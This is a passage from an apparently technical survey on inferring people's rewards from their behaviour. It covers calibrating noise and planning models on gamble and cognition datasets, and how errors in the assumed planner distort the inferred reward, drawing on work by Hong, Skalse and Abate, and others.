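If the reward is known, the observer can infer the beliefs instead. An experimenter who knows that the prize is worth 4 and that λ = 1 can deduce from the 73 per cent that the person expects to win half the time. If λ is also unknown, the experimenter can find both λ and the believed probability q by observing the person's choices with a second prize. Suppose raising the prize to 6 doubles the log-odds from 1 to 2. Then q must satisfy 6q − 1 = 2(4q − 1), which gives q = 0.5 and λ = 1.

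Professional tennis provides a natural version of this experiment. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues used this assumption in 2025 to infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They also had to restrict the form of these beliefs.

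In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine applied a similar approach to people operating machines. They used tasks with known goals to learn what users believed about the controls. A machine can then use these beliefs to infer what the user wants in other tasks, or to replace each command with one that has the effect the user expected. In a study with 12 participants, replacing commands in this way improved their performance at landing a simulated spacecraft.

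When the rewards are unknown, the observer can replace the true transition probabilities in the previous section's formula with any beliefs and still get a reward that fits the behaviour in one environment. In 2016, Michael Herman and colleagues proposed estimating rewards and dynamics together. Such methods must restrict the beliefs, for example with Wei and colleagues' prior, because too many combinations of rewards and beliefs fit the behaviour.

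The formula also means that, in the varied-environments strategy, the rank condition from the previous section has to hold for the dynamics the demonstrator believes in. The observer learns nothing from a change the demonstrator doesn't notice. Suppose the door between the two rooms starts to stick half the time, but the demonstrator still expects it to open. They will behave exactly as before, so the observer has in effect watched the same environment twice.

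An observer who doesn't realise this will infer a wrong reward and take it to be the unique answer, because the true dynamics pass the rank test. When the policy is the same in both environments, the only solution makes v the same in every room, and the inferred reward is λ log π(a|s), the softened r_π, plus a constant. The demonstrator in the earlier example, who chose evenly in environment 1 but had rewards of −0.9 for leaving A and 1 for leaving B, would appear to have no preferences.

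The observer should therefore be suspicious when behaviour stays the same after a large change in the environment. The demonstrator may care only about the actions themselves, or may not have noticed the change. Telling them about it would help to distinguish the two. If they learn about the door only by trying it, their early choices will reflect their old beliefs, so the observer should not treat early and later choices as coming from one policy.

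Economists who doubt rational expectations sometimes ask people what they expect. Charles Manski has long advocated surveys in which people give numerical probabilities, such as the percentage chance that they will lose their job in the next year. In the gambling example, an answer of 50 per cent would let the observer deduce from the person's choices that the prize is worth 4 rather than 8. But the observer has to assume that people act on the probabilities they report, and someone who says a door sticks half the time may still act as if it always opens.

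## Whether a planner learned on some tasks holds on others

A temperature or planning horizon measured in one task helps an observer only if it still describes the person in another. Calibration and the shared-planner assumption both depend on this. Experiments suggest that people keep some habits in how they choose from task to task, but that the noise in their choices changes a good deal with the setting and with how the experimenter asks the question.

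### Thousands of gambles with known payoffs

Choices between paid gambles are a large source of calibration data, because the experimenter knows each gamble's payoffs and odds. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) presented more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems of this kind. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) used 9,831 problems to compare theories of choice. The researchers paid each participant according to one choice picked at random.

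They trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last. The first gave every sum of money a subjective value and weighted it by its true probability. It predicted which gamble most people would prefer in 81.4 per cent of problems. Making the probabilities subjective too raised this to 82.3 per cent, and a network that could combine all the information about both gambles in any way reached 84.8 per cent. The largest gain in accuracy came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other.

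A simpler model did almost as well, at 84.2 per cent. It mixes two ways of valuing money, in one of which losses count for more than gains of the same size. The mix depends on the gambles on offer, chiefly the largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary.

This comes close to learning a planner. The model predicts choice probabilities from payoffs and odds, even for new problems, so an observer could use it to infer unknown payoffs from people's choices. But an observer who takes money as the known reward must treat everything else that affects choices as part of the planner. If people really mind losing ten dollars more than they enjoy gaining ten, the planner then includes part of what they want. A helper who treated this stronger dislike of losses as a bias would take gambles for them that they wouldn't want.

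The model also mostly describes a group's average behaviour rather than an individual's. In *choices13k*, the public version of the dataset, each participant faced a problem five times, and the choice rate for each problem is averaged over participants. Suppose half the participants have a temperature (λ) of 0.5 and half have a temperature of 2. When one option is worth 1 unit more than the other, 75 per cent of all choices go to the better option, as they would for one person with a temperature of 0.9. When the difference is 4 units, 94 per cent do, which matches a temperature of 1.45. An observer who fitted a single planner to the averages would conclude that people become noisier as the difference in value grows, even though each person's temperature stays the same.

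Averages can also make people seem to want different things in different tasks. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the share of people who choose a safe option with the share whose valuations favour it. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the safe option. If those 60 choose it 51 per cent of the time and the other 40 never do, it receives 31 per cent of choices. If the 60 always value it more highly and the other 40 do so 49 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of valuations favour it. Yet each person favours the same option more often than not in both tasks. Even under the paper's strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, half of all conceivable pairs of shares remain possible.

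### From the laboratory to the internet

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained on one set of gambles could predict choices in another. The laboratory set came from a 2015 competition and had 446 participants and 150 problems. The online set was choices13k, whose participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Because 150 problems are too few to train a network, they first trained the laboratory network on choices simulated by a psychological model.

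The table converts their results into typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, for the share of choices that go to a given gamble. The networks had not trained on any of the test problems.

| Network | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Trained on online choices | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, noise added | 12.0 | 12.4 |

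The two groups differed most where one gamble was clearly better. For example, gamble A pays $96 with a probability of 90 per cent, $14 with 5 per cent and $12 with 5 per cent. Gamble B pays $96 with a probability of 85 per cent, $90 with 5 per cent and $12 with 10 per cent. A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more. In 95 per cent of such problems, laboratory participants chose the better gamble between 84 and 100 per cent of the time. For online participants, the range was 62 to 97 per cent.

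Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were simply noisier. Their adjusted model treats 27.6 per cent of them as guessing and multiplies the log-odds of the rest by 0.62, equivalent to raising the temperature by about 60 per cent. If a gamble gets 95 per cent of choices in the laboratory, the model predicts that it will get 76 per cent online. These two adjustments removed more than half of the laboratory network's disadvantage on the online problems.

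So the laboratory network had learned which gambles people tend to favour, and this carried over to the online workers, but it had not learned how reliably those workers act on their leanings. Laboratory data could not have revealed this, and Thomas and colleagues had to fit both numbers to the online choices. An observer who interpreted those choices with the laboratory planner would mistake guessing for weak preferences. However, the two groups were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that any one person plans differently in different places.

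A stronger theory of how people choose may help a model transfer to new tasks. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories* (2025) combines machine learning with BEAST, a theory in which people weigh a gamble's average payoff against several kinds of mental simulation of its possible payoffs. The combined model predicted choices in unfamiliar experimental contexts better than directly using behaviour from other contexts as the prediction.

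### One model for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, studied far more than gambles. They built Centaur by further training a language model on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all rewritten as text. Given a description of an experiment and a record of what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

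Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 64 per cent to the choices made by participants it had not trained on, compared with 57 per cent for specialised cognitive models. It also predicted choices better than a specialised model when the task changed. When a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur's figure was 60 per cent and the specialised model's was 54 per cent. In a game with three options, where the closest training games had two, the figures were 66 and 38 per cent.

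The result is less impressive for logical reasoning, an entirely new domain, where the extra training raised the typical probability from 15 to 19 per cent. The questions were based on a law school admission test that offers five answers to each. If the experiment kept all five, giving each an equal chance would have scored 20 per cent.

A model can predict a participant's next choice from their earlier ones without a planner. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option usually pays and the other usually doesn't, until the two swap without warning. Somebody who plays the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times repeats their previous choice 98 of 99 times. A model that always predicts a repeat is therefore almost always right, although it contains no reward and would never switch from the first option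 if it played the game itself.

Namazova and colleagues made Centaur play alone by feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs, it never switched after the swap. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't. It also made substantially more errors than people in a card-sorting test outside its training. Binz and colleagues had also run the second game, and found that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. But they measured total reward and a fitted bonus for exploring, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often each successive choice was the best one.

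A planner also has to respond to its reward. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of four experiments with a command to always answer J. If Centaur had followed the command, it would have predicted J every time and fitted the participants badly. It still fitted them better than the specialised models did in all four. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the participants' answers, Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four. The preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already raised a similar suspicion.

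The test with misleading instructions is not conclusive, because the text still included each participant's choices and points, and Centaur predicted better with the correct instructions. But an observer using Centaur to infer a reward would have to find which goal makes it behave like the demonstrator. This works only if Centaur's behaviour changes with the goal as a person's would.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur may not work as a mind does, since a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same answers. This matters less for inferring rewards, because the observer needs a planner that returns the right policy for every relevant environment and reward, however it works inside. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more worrying argument that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. That could include behaviour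 from planners that ignore their reward, which can be very regular.

Some evidence also favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments with 25 participants each, all simulated by Centaur. Tests on ten experiments with real people showed that such theories can generalise to humans. This makes Centaur a promising source of hypotheses about planners, although a theory that predicts choices must still identify which part of them comes from the reward.

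### One person, several levels of noise

Noise can also differ between tasks that the same person does within an hour. In Ghosal and colleagues' study, participants' comparisons of routes were nearly optimal, so fitting a temperature helped only with their steering. They steered at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they hesitated, but they could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. Fitting helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it could then rely on the less noisy kind.

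This study can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the slippery controls. The participants also did all their steering first, so practice may have made them better at the comparisons. How far ahead people plan also seems to vary, since the search budgets Jacob and colleagues inferred from two games correlated with task difficulty.

People may also pay more attention to some of their preferences than to others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or is too busy to think about it.

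In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the laptop. Each feature φ_i has a weight θ_i, which measures how much the person cares about it, and a rationality level β_i, which measures how consistently they act on it. The probability of a route τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Only the product β_i θ_i affects behaviour, so the person may have a θ_i near zero or a β_i near zero.

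Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes the same reward for both sets of demonstrations but different rationality levels. For the new demonstrations, it sets a high level for the features it asked about and a low level for the rest, and it does the reverse for the original ones. The researchers tuned the high and low values on simulated people rather than having the robot learn them from the person.

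Twelve participants then guided a real robot arm. When the robot named a feature, their demonstrations improved the inferred reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same data lowered the score by 0.017 when the analysis treated all the demonstrations alike, so whether the extra demonstrations helped depended on the assumption about the planner. The effect is small, though, and the initial demonstrations were a fixed set, so the experiment doesn't measure how one person's attention changes. Merker and colleagues also told participants that all the features mattered. Outside the laboratory, someone who doesn't care about the laptop might avoid it out of politeness because the robot mentioned it, and the robot would wrongly infer a preference.

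Noise in perception can change which option a person favours. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* proposes that people perceive sums of money imprecisely and combine these perceptions with their expectations. Suppose payoffs are typically about 12, and someone can take 10 for certain or a 50% chance of 24. If they perceive the amounts clearly, the gamble looks better because it is worth 12 on average. If their perception is so noisy that they shade each amount halfway towards 12, the certain 10 seems like 11 and the 24 seems like 18. The gamble then seems worth only 9, so they take the certain payoff. Brain imaging in the study linked people's risk attitudes to fluctuations in how noisily their brains represented the amounts. An observer who assumed constant noise might mistake the effects of these fluctuations for changes in what the person wants.

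People may also switch methods deliberately. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* uses machine learning to find the best rule of thumb for each kind of environment and compares these rules with the strategies people use. Someone who switches rules this way still formally has a single planner, because D takes the environment as an input and can depend on it in any way.

### What it costs to let the planner vary

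If the planner can vary freely from task to task, calibration is useless. Suppose the observer has learned a person's planners D₁ to D_m perfectly from m calibration tasks, and then sees a policy π in a new environment w. The equation to solve is

π = D_{m+1}(w, r)

and nothing connects D_{m+1} to the planners already learned. It could be the planner that returns π for every reward, in which case r could be anything. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's original problem again.

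The safest remedy is to calibrate on tasks very similar to the target. For example, an observer interpreting the choices of hurried online workers would calibrate on hurried online workers. This adds no unknowns to the planner, but the observer must know the rewards in the calibration tasks. It's easy to pay people to choose between gambles, but much harder to find a task that resembles choosing a career and where the observer already knows what the person wants.

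Another remedy is a hierarchical planner, a model in which each task has its own parameters, but these cluster around a common mean. Suppose calibration shows that the log of the temperature λ varies across tasks in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then 95 per cent of tasks have a temperature between about 0.4 and 2.7. If the person picks A over B 88 per cent of the time in a new task, A is probably worth between 0.75 and 5.3 units more than B.

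Observing more choices between A and B won't narrow this range, because the observer can learn only the ratio of the reward difference to λ from them. With more calibration tasks, the observer could estimate the spread of temperatures more accurately but wouldn't reduce it. The observer can still tell that the person prefers A, because a bell curve for log λ rules out negative temperatures.

The same approach can be applied across people instead of tasks. Peterson and colleagues started from their model of the whole group and adjusted it to each participant. The adjusted model's mean squared error on a participant's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard theory adjusted in the same way. Starting from the group model helps most when there is little data on each person, but it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average.

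The observer can also make the planner's parameters depend on features of the task, such as the time limit. This can remove much of the unexplained variation, but the observer has to know the form of the relationship. Suppose λ is 1 without time pressure and 2 under mild pressure. Two steps of pressure beyond that, λ will be 4 if each step adds 1, or 8 if each step doubles it. Every inferred reward difference will be twice as large in the second case. The observer can't tell which is right by calibrating only at the two lower levels.

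In *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, Higashi learns such relationships from data. One network summarises a person's choices in one task as a few numbers, and another uses those numbers to produce a model of how the same person chooses in a different task. This avoids choosing a formula in advance, but training the networks requires data from people who have done both tasks.

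Another difficulty arises if the relevant features include the rewards themselves, as they do in Peterson and colleagues' mixture model, because the rewards in a new task are what the observer is trying to find. Suppose the observer knows that λ is 1 when the best option is worth less than 3 units and 2 otherwise. If B is worth nothing and the person picks A 88 per cent of the time, A could be worth 2 units, with λ = 1, or 4 units, with λ = 2. The observer could find out which by adding a payment worth 1 unit to B. The person would then pick A 73 per cent of the time if A is worth 2 units, and 82 per cent of the time if it is worth 4.

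## How errors in the assumed planner change the inferred reward

However carefully an observer calibrates a planner, it will differ a little from the demonstrator's own, so it matters how much this difference changes the inferred reward. Each improvement in our models of people helps if small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the reward, but if they can cause large ones, a nearly correct model may be no safer than a crude one.

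### Confident and wrong

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her a reward of R, and finishing later is very slightly worse. An optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never.

Two observers inferred R from Alice's behavior. The first assumed optimal planning plus softmax noise and, after Alice had waited six days, was almost certain that R was less than 1 and that she didn't care about the task. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became certain of this. When Alice finally did the work, the first observer attributed the whole sequence to noise, and the estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value.

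More data does not cure the problem. As the data grow, standard methods converge on the reward that minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the policy the assumed planner D̂ would produce:

r̂ = argmin over r of E_s[KL(π(·|s) ‖ D̂(r)(·|s))]

KL(p‖q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over the actions. It is zero when p and q agree and grows as q gets worse at predicting actions drawn from p. If the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred reward r̂ is only the best fit available under that planner and need not be close to the true reward.

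Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. Suppose one theory, which is false, is that the person enjoys boring work and does it 99 per cent of the time. A second theory has the right goal but a slightly wrong planner, so it gives each day's actual choice a probability of only 94 per cent. The false theory fits the 100 days better, by a factor of about 1.8. After ten such stretches, the odds in its favour are about 350 to 1.

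Watching this person in a new situation, such as one with a shortcut to the goal, would show that the theory is false. The false theory is harder to detect in Steinhardt and Evans's other example, in which Bob would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, so even unlimited data from those situations would not rule it out.

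### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a limit on how inaccurate the inferred reward can be when the assumed planner is wrong. They describe the reward by parameters θ, with true value θ*, and measure the assumed planner's error by KL divergence.

Their first result is that there is no general limit on how far a small error in the assumed planner can shift the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed planner and any finite set of demonstrations, they construct a true planner that is as close as you like to the assumed one for every state and reward, yet the inferred θ̂ is far from θ*. In the theorem, the squared error is above half its largest possible value. That constant looks too high, since an estimate in the middle of a range is never more than half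 the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the squared range. The conclusion still holds with a lower constant.

The construction raises the demonstrator's probability density in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and θ near 1 means that they like high numbers. An observer who sees the choice 1 infers that θ is near 1. But people who like low numbers might be a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval next to 1 than the observer assumes, in which case the choice could be better evidence of a low θ. If the interval is narrow enough, they still choose from it less than once in a million times, so the real planner is almost identical to the assumed one. Hong and colleagues think such an error is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data.

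Their second result gives a condition that rules out such cases. It requires log π̂(a|s;θ), the log-probability of each action under the assumed planner, to be strongly concave in θ: it must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, for some c > 0. Then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π̂(·|s;θ*))]

Hong and colleagues impose the strong concavity condition on the true planner too, and their proof mistakes one term for a KL divergence. With unlimited data, a shorter proof works with the condition on the assumed planner alone. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̂(a|s;θ) over the demonstrator's choices. Since θ̂ minimises L, strong concavity gives (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂). Both L(θ*) and L(θ̂) equal the entropy of the demonstrator's choices plus a KL divergence. The entropies cancel and the divergence at θ̂ is non-negative, so the difference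 is at most the divergence at θ*.

For example, suppose a person prefers A to B by 2 units and has a temperature of 2, so they pick A 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 would expect someone with that preference to pick A 88 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.083. If the reward difference must lie between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045 and the bound on the squared error is 3.7. The observer actually infers a difference of 1, so the squared error is 1. If differences of up to 10 were possible, c would be about 0.00005 and the bound would exceed 3,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who almost always take the better option.

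The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. On one small grid in the paper, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics can cause. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants of proportionality are large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9. This is over a hundred times the divergence that halved the estimate above.

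Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In simulations on three grids, where demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or were too impatient, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the divergence. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a network to imitate them. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation into the assumed planner.

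In all of these experiments the unknown reward was a single number, either the value of the goal square or the position of the landing pad, so the shaping ambiguity could not arise. When the reward can be any table of numbers, some changes to it leave the log-probabilities unchanged, so c is zero and the bound no longer applies.

### Which errors a planner model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reward and ask which true planners D an observer can safely mistake for D̂. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, generalise the definition. Let d(r₁, r₂) measure how much two rewards differ. In a fixed environment, D̂ is ε-robust to misspecification with D if

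1. whenever D̂(r₁) = D(r₂), d(r₁, r₂) ≤ ε;
2. whenever D̂(r₁) = D̂(r₂), d(r₁, r₂) ≤ ε;
3. D̂ can produce every policy that D can produce;
4. D̂ and D are different planners.

The first condition does most of the work. If the true reward is r₂ and the observer infers r₁, the two must be close.

Their Theorem 1 describes every tolerated error. Suppose that d(r₁, r₂) = 0 whenever D̂(r₁) = D̂(r₂). Then D̂ is ε-robust to misspecification with D if and only if D ≠ D̂ and there is a rule t, turning rewards into rewards, such that for every r

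D(r) = D̂(t(r)) and d(r, t(r)) ≤ ε

Suppose a rule t satisfies D̂(t(r)) = D(r) and keeps t(r) within ε of r for every reward r. This is enough, because if D̂(r₁) = D(r₂), then D̂(r₁) = D̂(t(r₂)), so r₁ is at distance zero from t(r₂) and therefore within ε of r₂. Conversely, condition 3 guarantees that for every r there is a reward t(r) with D̂(t(r)) = D(r), and condition 1 puts t(r) within ε of r.

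The rule t is like a relabelling, but it need not be one-to-one. An observer can therefore safely confuse two planners exactly when one is a relabelled version of the other and the relabelling hardly changes the reward.

The 2022 paper applies the same idea with a stricter, all-or-nothing standard for whether two rewards agree. The table shows which errors each common model tolerates.

| Assumed planner | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly | Inferred reward has the right optimal policies |
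|---|---|---|
| Optimal | no errors tolerated | no errors tolerated |
| Boltzmann | wrong temperature only | any planner that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest |
| Entropy-regularised | wrong temperature only | no simple description |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust, because the demonstrator's noise can follow almost any pattern as long as the best action in each state is also the most common one. The student who starts papers too late breaks this rule. Ranking all policies correctly requires a much stricter condition. The assumed temperature can be wrong, but the demonstrator's must be the same in every state, so a demonstrator who is more careful in some states than in others violates the model.

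None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that even nearly correct values for these don't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

They measure d by removing differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, scaling both rewards to the same length and taking half the distance between them. The result is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way, 1 for opposite rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated rewards. They prove that if reward shaping does not change a planner's policies, a wrong discount factor rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5, however small the mistake. The only exception is an environment where actions do not affect what happens next.

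Suppose a person can travel directly or make a stop on the way, and their behaviour shows that the stop makes the trip worse by 1 unit. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes it is 0.91. Under that assumption, a reward of −1 for going to the stop and 0 for leaving it fits the behaviour, but so does a reward of 181 for going there and −200 for leaving, because 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1. If the observer later learns the right discount factor and plans with the second reward, the stop appears to be worth 181 − 0.90 × 200 = +1, and the observer wrongly sends the person to the stop.

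The rewards have to be about 200 times the size of the preference they reverse. Capping the size of rewards doesn't remove the problem, because smaller rewards can still reverse a smaller preference. Assuming more about the form of the reward can remove it, but only if the observer is right about the form. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

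Wrong assumptions about the dynamics cause similar problems when the reward depends on where the demonstrator lands. On a slippery grid, a step to the right might lead right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A demonstrator who gets 1 for each outcome expects 1 from the step, and so does one who gets −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery will conclude that both like landing directly to the right, although the second dislikes it.

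Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which policies vary continuously with rewards is robust to every small change in the observed policy. Someone who picks A 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but rank the options in opposite order. In a one-step choice, a person so close to indifference loses little from getting the wrong option, but Skalse and Abate's measure does not reflect this because it scales both rewards to the same length.

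### When a bias reveals more

A systematic bias need not make inference harder if the observer models it correctly, as with the short-sighted driver who overtakes only when speed matters a lot. Chan and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

I(θ; D(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ|D(θ))

A planner is informative if different rewards lead it to different policies, even if those policies are bad. Chan and colleagues prove that in some one-step choices, a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward because the same option is better whatever the reward is, while a Boltzmann person's choice probabilities identify the reward completely.

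The driving simulation had four possible rewards, so an observer started with an uncertainty of log 4, or 1.39. The table shows results for drivers who planned different numbers of steps ahead, when the observer knew that number. The last two columns come from a different inference method. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the true and inferred reward parameters, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction.

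| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity to true reward | Return from using inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A gain of 0.69 equals the information in one yes-or-no answer, which is consistent with the two kinds of manoeuvre seen in the most short-sighted drivers. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four rewards.

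The benefit depends on modelling the demonstrator correctly. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased demonstrators as Boltzmann ones, the inferred reward could be worse than the initial guess made before seeing any behaviour. On one of their grids, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. A Boltzmann demonstrator would do that only if the nearby reward were nearly as good, so an observer who assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator overestimates the nearby reward.

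An approximately right model often did well, though. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann noise, as was mistaking a low discount factor for a short planning horizon or the reverse.

This seems to conflict with the theorem on discount factors because the theorem covers the worst case over all rewards, while Chan and colleagues' simulations measure typical results over only 64 rewards in random environments. Each reward was made of three numbers with four possible values, so the set was unlikely to include pairs like 181 and −200. No theorem yet establishes how simple people's rewards must be for the simulations to be the better guide.

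### Calibration and pooling with a wrong planner

Calibration can reduce the error in the assumed planner, but whether that is enough depends on the kind of error. An error in the temperature, however large, doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the worst case, an error in the discount factor or the dynamics can make the ranking wrong however small it is, so the observer also needs to restrict the possible rewards.

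For a reward with few parameters, Hong and colleagues' bound can be used to set a target for the planner's accuracy. With c = 0.045, it guarantees a squared error below 0.1 only if the divergence is below about 0.002. For someone who picks A 88 per cent of the time, the planner would have to predict that figure to within about 2 percentage points. The network that Thomas and colleagues trained on laboratory gambles was typically off by 7 points on new problems from the same laboratory. At a temperature of 1, an error of that size around 88 per cent would put A's advantage anywhere between 1.5 and 2.9 units instead of 2. That may be accurate enough to choose between A and B for this person, but not to weigh their wants against someone else's.

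Pooling environments averages out the error only if its direction differs between environments. In the earlier example, a person with a temperature of 1 chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble on a prize worth 4. The observer wrongly assumes that the person knows the true odds. The table shows the value the observer infers for the prize under three kinds of false belief about the odds. The last row pools equal numbers of choices from all three gambles.

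| True chance of winning | Overestimates it by a third | Adds 25 percentage points | Shifts it halfway to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| All three pooled | 5.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Pooling gambles works well in the last column, where the person overestimates the odds of long shots and underestimates those of likely wins. In the other two columns, the estimate stays too high however many gambles the observer adds. The shared-planner strategy has the same weakness, because a bias missing from the shared planner distorts the reward estimate in every task.

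Combining environments can magnify an error in the assumed planner. In the two rooms with the sticking door, suppose the demonstrator has no preferences but leans slightly towards room A when the door sticks, choosing to stay 52 per cent of the time when in A and 48 per cent when in B. An observer who assumes an entropy-regularised planner will infer, up to a constant, rewards of −0.9 for trying to leave A and 1 for trying to leave B. If the demonstrator had the same habit in both environments, the observer would infer a preference of only 0.08 for staying in A. The error is much larger when the habit changes with the door because the observer takes any change in behaviour between environments as evidence about future value. As with errors in the estimated dynamics, it is largest when the environments are nearly alike.

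### Detecting a wrong planner

An entropy-regularised planner can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a good fit in one environment is no evidence that the planner is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from estimating the policy and solving the Bellman equation, but takes the planner as given. The paper also proves that log π(a|s) compares policies as accurately as the true reward while the environment and discount factor stay the same. If the planner is wrong, comparing policies this way favours those that choose the demonstrator's usual actions.

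With a second environment, the observer can test whether a single reward fits the policies in both. On a grid with 100 squares and five actions, the two policies contain 800 independent numbers, and a reward has 499 once we ignore the constant. If the environments pass the rank test, a single reward can fit both policies only if they satisfy 301 equations. To run the test, the observer finds the best single reward and checks whether it fits significantly worse than two unrestricted policies.

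The two rooms give only one such equation. About 100 choices in each room of each environment would be enough to show, at two standard errors, that the demonstrator discouraged by the sticking door violates it, but the demonstrator who leans towards room A satisfies it exactly.

A test can fail because the assumed planner is wrong, because the demonstrator's wants have changed, or because the demonstrator hasn't noticed that the door sticks, and the failure alone doesn't show which. With enough data, almost any model will fail, so the size of the disagreement matters more than its statistical significance. In the middle column of the gambling table, the separate estimates run from 5.3 to 8.0, and a helper can use that range to judge how far to distrust them.

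The first column would pass, since a prize worth 5.3 explains all three gambles. A held-out calibration task can expose this error. The experimenter sets the prize at a known value of 4, keeps that value out of the fitting, and compares it with the value the method infers. Testing only how well the method predicts behaviour is not enough, because Shah and colleagues' joint training predicted behaviour best of all while its inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

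When no reward is known, Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward rather than average accuracy. For the person with 99 days of boring work, that means offering a shortcut to the goal and seeing whether they take it.
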